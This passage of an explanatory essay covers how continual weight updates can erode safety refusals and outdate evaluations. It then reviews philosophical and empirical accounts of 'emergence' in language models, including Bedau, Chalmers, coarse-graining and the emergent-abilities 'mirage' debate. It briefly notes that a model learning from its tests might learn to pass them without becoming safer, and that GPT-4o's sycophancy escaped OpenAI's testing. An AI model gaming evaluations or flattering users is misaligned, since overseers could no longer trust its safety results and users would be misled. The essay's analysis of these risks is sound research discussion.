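The essay connects this to forgetting. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by adjusting the same weights that hold its other abilities, so later updates can overwrite the refusals too. The computer scientist Yejin Choi similarly warned at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests may not be valid for a model that keeps learning.

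Developers can still test each update before release, as Cursor does with every checkpoint, so that people use only versions that have passed. But a five-hour cycle leaves no time for experts to spend weeks probing a model for help with biological weapons. Small declines can also add up. If a company updates its model every five hours and accepts any checkpoint that scores no more than 0.1 points below its predecessor on a safety test, the score could fall by about 14 points in a month without any checkpoint failing.

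The essay proposes "drift bounds", which would compare each version with the one that evaluators originally examined and require a new evaluation once the difference became too large. Someone would still have to decide what to measure, and OpenAI's many measurements in April 2025 did not include sycophancy.

That case also shows that freezing a model does not make its evaluation reliable. GPT-4o's weights did not change after OpenAI tested them, yet the tests missed the problem. A product can also change while its weights stay fixed, because saved notes and web pages can alter its behaviour after testing. The essay sets such changes aside because they are easier to undo than changes to the weights, but an evaluator who tests only the weights would still miss them.

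Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue more directly for continued learning. They say that models trained by reinforcement learning should keep adapting after release whenever their operators can still measure how well they perform, as with recommenders and coding assistants. They reason that a model that fits current conditions may fail when those conditions change, and that freezing its weights only delays the problem. If they are right, the evaluation of a frozen model can also go out of date, because the model meets situations its testers did not foresee. But an evaluator can at least rerun the old tests on the same weights to find out whether the model or its surroundings have changed.

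Testing a changing model more often is not a complete answer either, because a model that also learns from the tests may learn to pass them instead of becoming safer. The essay therefore suggests keeping detailed logs of what a model has learned and separating the parts that hold safety behaviour from those that learn during use. Tandon and colleagues' fixed layers are a simple example of such a separation, though the team added them to preserve knowledge and did not test refusals.

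The essay also expresses the hope that researchers will learn to identify the internal mechanisms behind refusals and check that they are still intact after each batch of updates. These checks might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed. The necessary tools do not yet exist, because current methods for studying a network's internal workings rely on its weights staying fixed.

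## What "emergence" means, and whether it depends on the observer

A frozen model's answer follows from its weights, its context and any random draws. Researchers, journalists and members of the US Congress still call some of its abilities "emergent", but they don't all mean the same thing. Under the best-known definition for language models, from Wei and colleagues in 2022, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Philosophers and scientists were using the word long before that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, an emergent thing, in the general sense, depends on its parts but is also in some way autonomous from them. Definitions differ on what this autonomy is, and on whether it is a fact about the system or about the people studying it.

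### New properties under old laws

In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted reductionism, the claim that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws. Many physicists had not distinguished this from the claim that someone who knew those laws could reconstruct the rest of science from them. Anderson rejected this second, "constructionist" claim because large collections of particles have properties that nobody would find by extrapolating from a few.

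An ammonia molecule, for example, is a small pyramid, and the laws that govern it are the same for the pyramid and its mirror image. The molecule turns inside out about 30 billion times a second, so on average it spends equal time in each form. Hydrogen phosphide, which has the same shape and twice the weight, turns inside out a tenth as often. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, does not do it at all, and living things make sugar in only one of its two mirror-image forms. The same laws govern all three molecules, but the larger sugar molecule does not show their symmetry. Knowing the laws may also be of little immediate help. Physicists knew all the fundamental laws needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before anyone explained it.

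This kind of novelty doesn't require matter to break a physical law, so it is compatible with a fixed function. An explainer by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, traces part of the use of "emergence" in AI to Anderson's article, which inspired the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt to define emergence as qualitative change that comes from quantitative increases in scale. Wei and colleagues referred to that definition.

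### A glider in the Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead, and its rules involve no randomness. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three of them are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

A glider is a pattern of five living cells. With # for a living cell and a dot for a dead one, it develops like this:

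```
start    step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
.#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
```

After four steps, the original shape reappears one cell lower and one cell further right, so the glider seems to move diagonally. No cell moves, and neither gliders nor motion appear in the rule.

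*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) gives an exact criterion for cases like this. A large-scale property of a system is weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the small-scale rule and the outside conditions, but only by simulation, applying the rule step by step. In a closed deterministic system such as Life, the only outside condition is the starting pattern.

A lone glider does not meet this criterion, because anyone who has worked through four steps knows that after four million steps it will be a million cells further along the diagonal. But the criterion does apply to whether a random starting pattern will soon produce a glider. A few cases are easy, such as an empty grid, but for most patterns the only way to find out is to run them. Of two random grids that Bedau shows, one had a glider emerging by step 26 and the other had none by step 115. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino,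 grows irregularly and throws off gliders before it settles down after 1,103 steps. As far as anyone knew, running it was the only way to find out whether it would ever stop growing.

A fully deterministic system can therefore have many weakly emergent properties. The same reasoning applies to a language model if we treat the weights and arithmetic as the rule and the context as the starting pattern. Some facts about its output can be known without simulation, such as that it can never produce a token missing from its vocabulary. Its score on a mathematics test is a better candidate for weak emergence, because developers find the score by running the model, not by deriving it from the weights. But nobody has proved that a large model's abilities can't be derived by some shorter route than running it, so calling them weakly emergent in this sense is a reasonable conjecture.

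Critics have objected that the definition is really about human ignorance, an objection that *Strengthening Weak Emergence* attributes to the philosopher Jessica Wilson. Bedau answers that whether a shortcut exists is a formal matter, like whether a proof exists. A being with unlimited calculating speed would finish the simulation sooner than a person but would still have to run it. This answer is persuasive only if "simulation" has an exact meaning, and Wolfram's computational irreducibility faces the same difficulty.

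### Why strong emergence would conflict with the fixed-function view

Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, uses "weak emergence" more loosely, for high-level facts that are unexpected given the low-level principles. The formation of a glider is weakly emergent in this sense, because few people who read the rule would expect it. A phenomenon is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it from the low-level truths, even in principle. Gliders are not strongly emergent, because they follow from the rule and the starting pattern. Both definitions also appear in the 2006 chapter *Strong and weak emergence*.

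The fixed-function view rules out strongly emergent abilities. A model that can translate French gives suitable outputs for French inputs, and its arithmetic determines the probability of every output. With enough time, someone could work out the translation by hand from the weights and the French sentence. For the ability to be strongly emergent, the machine would have to print words that its arithmetic had not selected. Karvonen and colleagues saw no sign of such a mismatch when they recomputed a provider's output.

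Determinism alone does not rule out strong emergence. A version of Life could have an extra rule under which a cell comes alive whenever seven gliders form a ring around it. This world would still be deterministic, but nobody could deduce from the ordinary rule that the cell would come alive. Chalmers discusses such principles as "configurational laws" and knows of no compelling evidence for them, though some interpretations of quantum mechanics might involve one. The obstacle to strong emergence in a neural network is that engineers built the computer to carry out only ordinary arithmetic.

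Chalmers also distinguishes emergent behaviour from emergent qualities, and thinks consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence. Such a quality could in principle accompany a calculation without changing any result. The fixed-function view does not rule this out, because it concerns only outputs.

Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and of no use to science, and notes that its defenders kept citing the same papers from about 25 years earlier. CSET also says that definitions of this sort do not apply to deep learning.

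### Surprise as the mark of emergence

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing considered a version of this objection, that a machine can never surprise anyone. He replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated enough, or had calculated carelessly, before deciding what to expect. Critics might credit the surprise to his own mind and not to the machine, but the same would be true of a surprise from a book or another person. He thought the objection rested on the false assumption that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

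Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), made surprise part of a formal test. Their field studies lifelike behaviour in simulations and robots, and they worried that colleagues used "emergence" to avoid explaining their results. A system passes if it meets three conditions:

1. Design: someone built the system by describing local interactions between its parts, in one language.
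2. Observation: an observer who fully understands the design describes the overall behaviour of the running system in another language.
3. Surprise: the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

An imaginary ant invented by Christopher Langton passes the test for emergence. It moves one cell at a time on a grid of black and white cells. On a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. On a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. Over tens of thousands of moves, it builds a "highway", a repeating strip that extends forever in one direction. Simulated wasps that build realistic nests by following a table of local rules also pass. A wall-following robot fails, even though researchers in its field had called it emergent. Anyone who knows that it seeks walls and avoids obstacles can work out what it will do.

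Chalmers considered similar ideas in notes from 1990, which describe emergence as "a psychological property". One definition in the notes covers interesting properties that were not among the designer's goals. If an operating system starts to perform poorly at about 35 users, the number 35 is emergent in this sense, because no one chose it. Oddly, under this definition, skill at mathematics would count as emergent in a language model trained only to predict text, but would no longer count as emergent after developers rewarded the model for correct solutions.

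*The Calculi of Emergence* (Crutchfield, 1994) calls the detection of emergence essential to science but "inherently subjective". Its observer is anyone, or anything, that uses limited resources to build a model from measurements. Suppose that a source prints 0s and 1s. After a 0, either digit is equally likely, but after a 1 the next digit is always 0. An observer who only keeps totals sees something like a biased coin that gives 1 a third of the time. An observer who also remembers the previous digit discovers that two 1s never occur together, and so finds more order in the same source. On Crutchfield's account, observers who reach the limits of one kind of model have to invent another, and this is how new structure emerges for them.

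Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, go further and call emergence ultimately subjective. They describe six dots moving steadily around a circle. One observer thinks the dots are parts of a single turning wheel, so nothing has emerged. Another thinks they are robots reacting to one another, which would be weak emergence. The example shows that people can disagree when they see only the outward behaviour, but one of them may still be right, since opening up the system would reveal whether it was a wheel or a group of robots.

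### What happens when the surprise wears off

The observer-based view has a more serious problem, which is that people get used to things. In 1987 a programmer showed that simulated birds would flock realistically if each one avoided crowding its neighbours, matched their heading and stayed close to them. Ronald and colleagues accept that this was a clear case of emergence at the time, but by 1999 they thought it arguably no longer passed their test, because the method had become common in computer graphics. The simulated birds hadn't changed, and it seems strange that a system could lose a property because its observers had become better informed.

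Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, reply that some surprise does not fade. They imagine an engineer who uses simulated evolution to develop a robot that clears litter from offices. In tests it collects 72% of the items, so the engineer expects it to work. But the engineer cannot explain the robot's strange routes in terms of sensors and motors, and can only evolve it again if the office changes. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise". They also find it in neural networks that recognise handwriting. Someone who knows every weight still can't fully explain how the network will classify a new example, or predict the result without doing the exact computation.

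The reply saves the test by basing it on a lasting gap in understanding instead of a feeling. It also makes the test similar to Bedau's criterion, since "not without exact computation" resembles "only by simulation". But a network could fail the test and still meet Bedau's criterion. If researchers worked out what every part of the network did, the gap would close, but its answers might still be impossible to derive without running it.

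The dependence on an observer is an advantage for some purposes. Ronald and Sipper suggest that companies should review their testing more strictly when a product relies on emergent technology. This makes sense because the amount of testing a product needs depends on how well its makers currently understand it.

### Emergence as a simpler description that works

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that neither surprise nor a sudden jump is enough for emergence. They draw on complexity science, where emergence requires coarse-graining, which means replacing many small-scale details with a few larger-scale variables that still predict what happens. For example, an engineer can predict how water will flow through a pipe from its pressure and total mass, without tracking each molecule. Similarly, as long as nothing is in the glider's way, its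 position, direction and phase predict its future, and the individual cells can be ignored.

In their account, the term typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold:

- Scaling: adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly or abruptly, as when water freezes, and its new organisation needs a new description.
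- Compression: the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to become more accurate or efficient.
- Novel bases: the system finds a small "alphabet" of building blocks with which to encode regularities.
- Generalisation: abilities gained on one task also help with different tasks.

A jump in performance is not always emergent. A program that lacks its final control loop may fail completely and then work perfectly once someone adds the loop, but nobody would call that improvement emergent. Surprise is also an unreliable sign of emergence, because nobody knows exactly how much information about the world a model's training text contains, so it is hard to say which abilities should be surprising.

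Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two sources of complex behaviour. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple parts interact in simple ways and produce something complex, as when atoms form a crystal. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the system draws its complexity from a complex environment, as brains, economies and language models do. Training adjusts each of a language model's weights to fit an enormous body of text, so an impressive result may simply reflect the text. For knowledge-in systems, Krakauer and colleagues therefore require evidence of both the large-scale property and the small-scale mechanism that produces it, not just outward behaviour.

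By this standard, they judge the evidence for language models to be suggestive but incomplete. Their most promising kind of case is a network that formed an internal representation of the board in the board game Othello after being trained only on lists of legal moves. But another study described that representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and they see only weak evidence that the network relies on the representation. They also cite a few studies in which a network's internal structure appears to reorganise as its performance improves.

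Even a proven emergent ability would not amount to what they call emergent intelligence, which involves solving many problems with a few compact ideas. Pocket calculators have long been better than people at arithmetic without being intelligent in this sense. Solving harder problems would therefore not be enough to show emergent intelligence, because a system would also have to do it with few ideas.

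The position's treatment of training is a weak point. Krakauer and colleagues write that if extensive training "programs" a large-scale property, people would hardly call it emergent. Yet their examples of knowledge-in emergence include flocking birds and the visual system, which evolution shaped over a long period. The requirement to identify a mechanism and a coarse-graining applies equally to trained and evolved systems, but it doesn't explain why training should count against a property when evolution does not.

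### Who chooses the coarse-graining

Coarse-graining requires someone to choose which details to ignore, so it may make emergence depend on the observer again. A small example shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose a cat lives in a house with four rooms. Rooms 1, 2 and 3 are connected, and a cat in one of them is equally likely to be in any of the three a minute later. Room 4 is closed, so a cat in room 4 stays there.

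An observer can group the rooms in several ways and compare the resulting descriptions by two measures. The first is the chance of correctly guessing the cat's next location from its present one. The second is effective information, the number of bits the present location gives about the next. Both assume that every location in the description is equally likely at the start.

| Description | Chance of a correct guess | Effective information |
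|---|---|---|
| Four separate rooms | 50% | 0.81 bits |
| Rooms 1–3 together, room 4 alone | 100% | 1 bit |
| Rooms 1–2 together, rooms 3–4 together | 67% | 0.08 bits |
| The whole house as one location | 100% | 0 bits |

Every grouping gives more correct guesses than the detailed description, including the useless one that treats the house as a single place, but only the first grouping has more effective information. Two people who chose different groupings or measures could therefore disagree about whether anything had emerged without either making a mistake.

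*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) includes dependence on the observer in its definition of emergence. Under this definition, emergence requires an allowed coarse-graining that does more than rename things and that improves a specified property. Once people have fixed the coarse-graining, the property and the rules for what is allowed, whether emergence occurs is no longer subjective. One example groups the nodes of two 450-node networks into nine communities each. Grouping raises three measures of cohesion in a network of loosely linked communities but lowers all three in a network whose communities form a ring. Since grouping reduces the size of both networks equally, the different results come from the networks themselves.

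They also consider choosing whichever coarse-graining improves the property most. This removes some of the arbitrariness, but people still have to choose the property and the constraints, and several coarse-grainings may tie. *Emergence and Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Systems and Observers* (2021) defines an observer-independent kind of emergence, but guarantees that independence only in an asymptotic limit.

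People choose which descriptions to try, but the house also limits which ones work. If an observer groups rooms 1 to 3 together, an exact rule holds, because a cat in any of those rooms will stay in the group. If the observer groups rooms 3 and 4 instead, there is no such rule, because a cat in room 3 has a one-in-three chance of staying in the group, while a cat in room 4 is certain to stay.

For neural networks, Krakauer and colleagues can also point to their compression condition, which concerns representations that the network itself uses. If a network represents the squares of a game board and uses that representation to predict moves, changing how it represents one square should change its predictions. An observer has to think of looking for the squares, but the result of the experiment does not depend on the observer. Internal use is therefore the best evidence that a coarse-graining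 belongs to the system.

### "Discovered, not designed"

CSET describes a much broader use of the word, in which every ability of a neural network is emergent. Programmers specify the network's basic structure and the training algorithm, but they do not enter facts such as "apples grow on trees". They learn what a new model can do by testing it, so its abilities are "discovered, not designed". People in most of computer science associate emergence with bugs, but deep learning developers rely on it to get the results they want.

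This correctly describes how developers make neural networks and helps explain why they can miss an ability. But it doesn't separate remarkable abilities from ordinary ones. Gradient descent, not a programmer, set the one-weight model's weight to 2.28, so multiplying by 2.28 would count as emergent, even though anyone can see how the model does it. CSET's more general account of emergence would exclude that case because it requires the whole to be hard to predict from its parts.

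Krakauer and colleagues see training towards a target as a reason to doubt that the resulting ability is emergent, because people rarely use the word for a property that a process aimed to produce. This is nearly the opposite of CSET's view that an ability is emergent because training produced it. Both can accept that a developer who rewards correct mathematics chooses the goal but does not write the method. They differ because CSET's use of the word concerns the method, while Krakauer and colleagues' doubt concerns the goal.

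The meaning shifts further in popular coverage. CSET cites a *60 Minutes* report that some AI systems were teaching themselves unexpected skills, an idea that was never part of any scientific definition.

The main senses compare as follows:

| Sense | What it requires | Does determinism exclude it? | Does it depend on who is looking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak emergence (Bedau) | The property follows from the parts and rules, but only simulation can derive it | No | No, once someone has specified the property and what counts as simulation |
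| Weak emergence (Chalmers) | The property is unexpected given the low-level principles | No | Yes |
| Strong emergence (Chalmers) | Nobody could deduce the property from the low-level facts, even in principle | Not by itself, but the fixed-function view excludes strongly emergent abilities | No |
| Surprise (Ronald and colleagues) | An observer knows the design but finds its link to the behaviour non-obvious | No | Yes |
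| Coarse-graining (Krakauer and colleagues) | A few larger-scale variables predict the behaviour, with a mechanism behind them | No | Partly, through the choice of variables, but much less if the system itself uses them |
| Learned, not designed (CSET) | Training produced the ability and no programmer wrote it | No | No, it depends on how developers made the system |

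## Whether abilities really appear suddenly as models grow

Krakauer and colleagues do not consider an ability emergent just because a test score jumps. But most of the dispute about emergence in language models has been about whether such jumps come from a change in the models or from how researchers score them.

### The original claim

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if "it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a graph of score against model size, the score for such an ability stays near the level of random guessing up to some size and then rises well above it. Extending the flat part of the line would give the wrong forecast for models beyond that size.

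Wei and colleagues collected results, mostly from earlier publications, for several families of models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. They plotted each model's score against the computation used to train it. Many of the tasks came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many contributors. In the main examples, the prompt included a few solved problems before the question, a method called few-shot prompting.

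Arithmetic gives the clearest numbers. According to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, had already noted the jump between the two largest versions.

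Other tasks looked similar. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 failed. Its developers thought the model's design might be to blame and proposed a different one, but PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later passed without that change.

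These sizes apply to models of that time. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters got between 98.5% and 100% of simple additions right. Wei and colleagues expected thresholds to change, and had already found 14 BIG-bench tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 and a LaMDA model, both more than twice its size, did not. They suggested better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. They therefore claim that an ability appears at some size within a family of similar models, and that this size can differ between families.

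### How steady progress can produce a jump

Wei and colleagues also warned that a strict scoring rule might make a series of small improvements look like a sudden one. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned this warning into a mathematical argument and tested it in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023).

Their starting point is that a model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows. For a model with N parameters, they use the formula

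loss = (N / c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability, that probability is

p = e^(−loss)

and it also rises smoothly with size. Now suppose that an answer has L tokens and that the scoring rule, called exact match, gives credit only if all of them are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

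accuracy ≈ p^L

A gentler rule counts the wrong tokens, and the average number is about L × (1 − p). For an answer of ten tokens, the two rules give very different impressions of the same progress:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 1 |

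The number of wrong tokens falls by one from each row to the next. Exact-match accuracy rises by only half a percentage point between the first two rows, but by about 24 points between the last two. Someone who had tested only the first three models might well have concluded that this kind of model could not do the task.

The same reasoning explains much of the jump in GPT-3's addition accuracy. If every answer had three digits, each equally and independently likely to be right, then accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% for a single digit. The model roughly doubles in size between the first two figures and grows thirteenfold between the last two, so accuracy per digit shows no sudden acceleration. This is only a rough check, because carrying links the digits of a sum. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that independence is false in practice and use it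 as an approximation.

Multiple-choice tests can create a jump in another way. A model usually gets credit for a question if it gives the right option the highest probability. With two options, an increase from 49% to 51% in the right option's probability changes the score from no credit to full credit. If this happens on many questions at about the same model size, the overall score rises sharply.

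Small test sets add to the problem because they can miss low success rates. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, which would make it look unable to do the task. On 10,000 questions, it would get about ten right.

### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When the answers had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped as the models grew. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and performance improved smoothly. A larger set of test questions showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer, roughly as p^L predicts.

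The second test was a survey of BIG-bench. If jumps were a property of the models, they should appear under most reasonable scoring rules, but at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed any. In a list of jumps that Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% occurred under exact match or the multiple-choice rule. This percentage is hard to interpret alone, because tasks scored only by those two rules cannot show a jump under any other. Schaeffer and colleagues provided better evidence by rescoring tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice score had jumped. They kept the models and questions the same but used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, and the jumps disappeared.

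For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where researchers had not reported any. In one experiment, small networks compressed photographs and then rebuilt them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the networks seemed to suddenly acquire the ability to rebuild images. In another experiment, models that classified handwritten characters improved gradually on single images as they grew, but suddenly when they had to get every image in a group right.

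Together, the tests show that a scoring rule can create a jump and that this probably happened in some of the best-known cases. They do not show that scoring rules created every reported jump. Schaeffer and colleagues write that they dispute only some earlier claims and that language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less cautious in an article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, where he said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

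Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object to using token edit distance to measure arithmetic skill. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. The objection is fair, but it does not affect the finding that steady progress on single digits can produce a jump in whole answers.

Berti and colleagues' second objection is stronger. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the small models' accuracy on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 0.1% to 1% takes up as much space as one from 10% to 100%. The graph shows that the small models' accuracy was above zero, but it also makes the last increase look similar to the earlier ones. Berti and colleagues point out that on some tasks accuracy still rose from under 10% to nearly 100% between one model and the next.

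Berti and colleagues also think the survey of BIG-bench used too strict a standard. The survey scored each set of results by dividing its total range by the typical change between neighbouring models, and counted the set as a possible jump only if the score exceeded 100. Berti and colleagues suggest that scores from 20 upwards might qualify. Their own example shows how hard it is to choose a cut-off. Four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% seem to show a clear jump, but their score is only 85 ÷ 10 = 8.5, below both cut-offs.

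### When only a correct answer is useful

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei accepts that some jumps disappear when scoring gives partial credit, but argues that they can still matter. A person who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would reveal little about whether the model can add.

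Brando Miranda, who co-wrote the mirage paper, defends partial credit in the AIhub interview *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024). Schools give marks to a pupil who makes one slip in a long calculation, because a forgotten carry doesn't show that the pupil knows no mathematics. Miranda and Wei have different purposes in mind. Partial credit is better for a teacher who wants to know how much a pupil has learned, but a customer who relies on an invoice needs the total to be right.

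In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once the jumps approach one metre. Barak argues that many real tasks, especially those involving reasoning, resemble the hurdle because one mistake can spoil everything that follows.

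The formula that Schaeffer and colleagues use against emergence also explains why sudden changes matter in practice. Suppose an agent has to complete 100 steps without an error. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it finishes about 0.6% of its tasks. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. An engineer who measures single steps would see only a slight improvement in a system that has gone from useless to reliable for its customers. A smoother metric can remove a jump from the graph without showing that the ability to finish whole tasks arrived gradually.

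The reply is limited, however, because if usefulness jumps only because a task has many steps, the jump is not evidence of anything unusual inside the model, and it could be predicted from the success rate for each step. Wei agreed that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it could predict the strict score, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could. Researchers have since made some progress. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes work that used such measures on very small models to help choose between sets of training data for larger ones. Barak doubts that such prediction will always be possible, because people often don't know how to break a task into predictable steps until they have solved it.

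Wei also rejects the idea that the jumps appear only because most graphs plot model size on a logarithmic scale, where each step to the right multiplies the size instead of adding to it. Wei redrew the arithmetic graph on an ordinary scale, and accuracy still rose sharply between GPT-3's 7-billion and 13-billion versions. Another objection is that accuracy would surely look smooth across models of every intermediate size, since one extra parameter cannot turn guessing into skill. Wei grants this, but notes that the curve would still be flat before it rose, and that the flat part would not show that a rise was coming.

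Finally, some jumps also appear under less strict scoring, so exact match alone cannot explain them. In Wei's examples, the loss for converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. Berti and colleagues list three more tasks with sharp changes under partial credit, including French–English translation and questions about chemical elements.

### Why a smooth average allows sudden changes

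The mathematical argument requires a model's loss on the task to fall smoothly. The main reason to believe it does is that scaling laws are smooth, but those describe the average loss over enormous amounts of varied text. *Predictability and Surprise* compares this average to the weather over a season, and a particular ability to the weather on a single day, which is much harder to predict.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a theory called the quantization model, in which a language model learns many separate skills, each abruptly, and the average loss looks smooth because there are so many. If a model had 10,000 equally important skills and each appeared at a different size, each would change the average loss by a step too small to see on a graph. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a very interesting hypothesis that deserves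 more study. They also accept that a different theory, in which the scaling law itself has breaks, could be true alongside their own explanation, with some jumps genuine and others due to the metric.

It therefore matters whether the loss on the particular task is smooth. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) found that, for GPT-3's arithmetic, the loss on the correct answer improved steadily with size. The same paper describes "phases of learning" in a simpler test, which asked models for the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest models gave the right names hardly any probability. Larger ones identified the question as being about a president but favoured George Washington for both. Only the largest got both right. The loss on the correct answer improved smoothly here too, but the models' most likely answers passed through stages that a person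 would describe as different levels of understanding.

### Thresholds in loss instead of size

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss, which depends on both size and data. They suggest using loss instead of size because a small model trained on more text can outperform a larger one. Meta's LLaMA-13B, for example, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU.

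The team trained more than 30 models from scratch, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. For three of them, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, they saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size.

On eight of the sets, including tests of general knowledge and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems.

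To test the metric argument, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The first was the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and it too stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The second was the Brier score, for which lower is better. It had already been falling before the threshold, which seems to support the mirage view. But Du and colleagues point out that a model can lower this score without knowing anything about the questions. On a question with four options, the Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, so equal probabilities give

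(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

A model that is completely confident in a wrong option gets a Brier score of 2, while one that gives four options equal probability gets 0.75. A model can therefore improve its score a great deal just by becoming less confident in its errors, and the models in this study did not get below 0.75 until they reached the threshold. This makes a smooth Brier curve weaker evidence of a gradually improving ability than it looks, and the same caution applies to the LaMDA test.

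Du and colleagues define an ability as emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This definition can account for the size thresholds that Wei and colleagues reported. Suppose that the loss can never fall below 1.7, that a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2.7, and that each fourfold increase in size halves the remaining gap. A model with 4 billion parameters has a loss of 2.2, and one with 16 billion has a loss of 1.95. An ability that requires a loss below 2.2 therefore starts to appear above 4 billion parameters. Training on more or better text would lower the loss of the smaller models and so move the threshold to a smaller size.

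*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) later found a similar result on a different kind of task, in which small models were trained to recall and continue sequences of numbers. Larger models gained each ability after fewer training examples, but models of nearly all sizes gained it at about the same loss.

The study by Du and colleagues is good evidence that some scores stay flat and then start to rise under a continuous measure. They describe performance as climbing gradually after the threshold, so the study does not show a sudden jump. They used continuous measures only on the two multiple-choice exams, so exact-match scoring could still explain the flat start on the word problems. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their training text and their way of splitting it into tokens, so other developers cannot look for the same number in their own models.

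It is also unclear what the models learned at the threshold. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, attribute jumps on MMLU to models learning to answer in the required multiple-choice format. If they are right, a model may have known many of the facts earlier and lacked only a way to connect them to the letters A to D. But this is unlikely to fully explain the results of Du and colleagues, whose reading-comprehension test used a similar format and showed no threshold. They think the exams showed a threshold because the questions are harder.

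### Whether the new ability is in-context learning

Another objection is that larger models may score higher because they are better at learning from examples, not because they have acquired dozens of separate abilities. The original tests gave the models solved examples to learn from.

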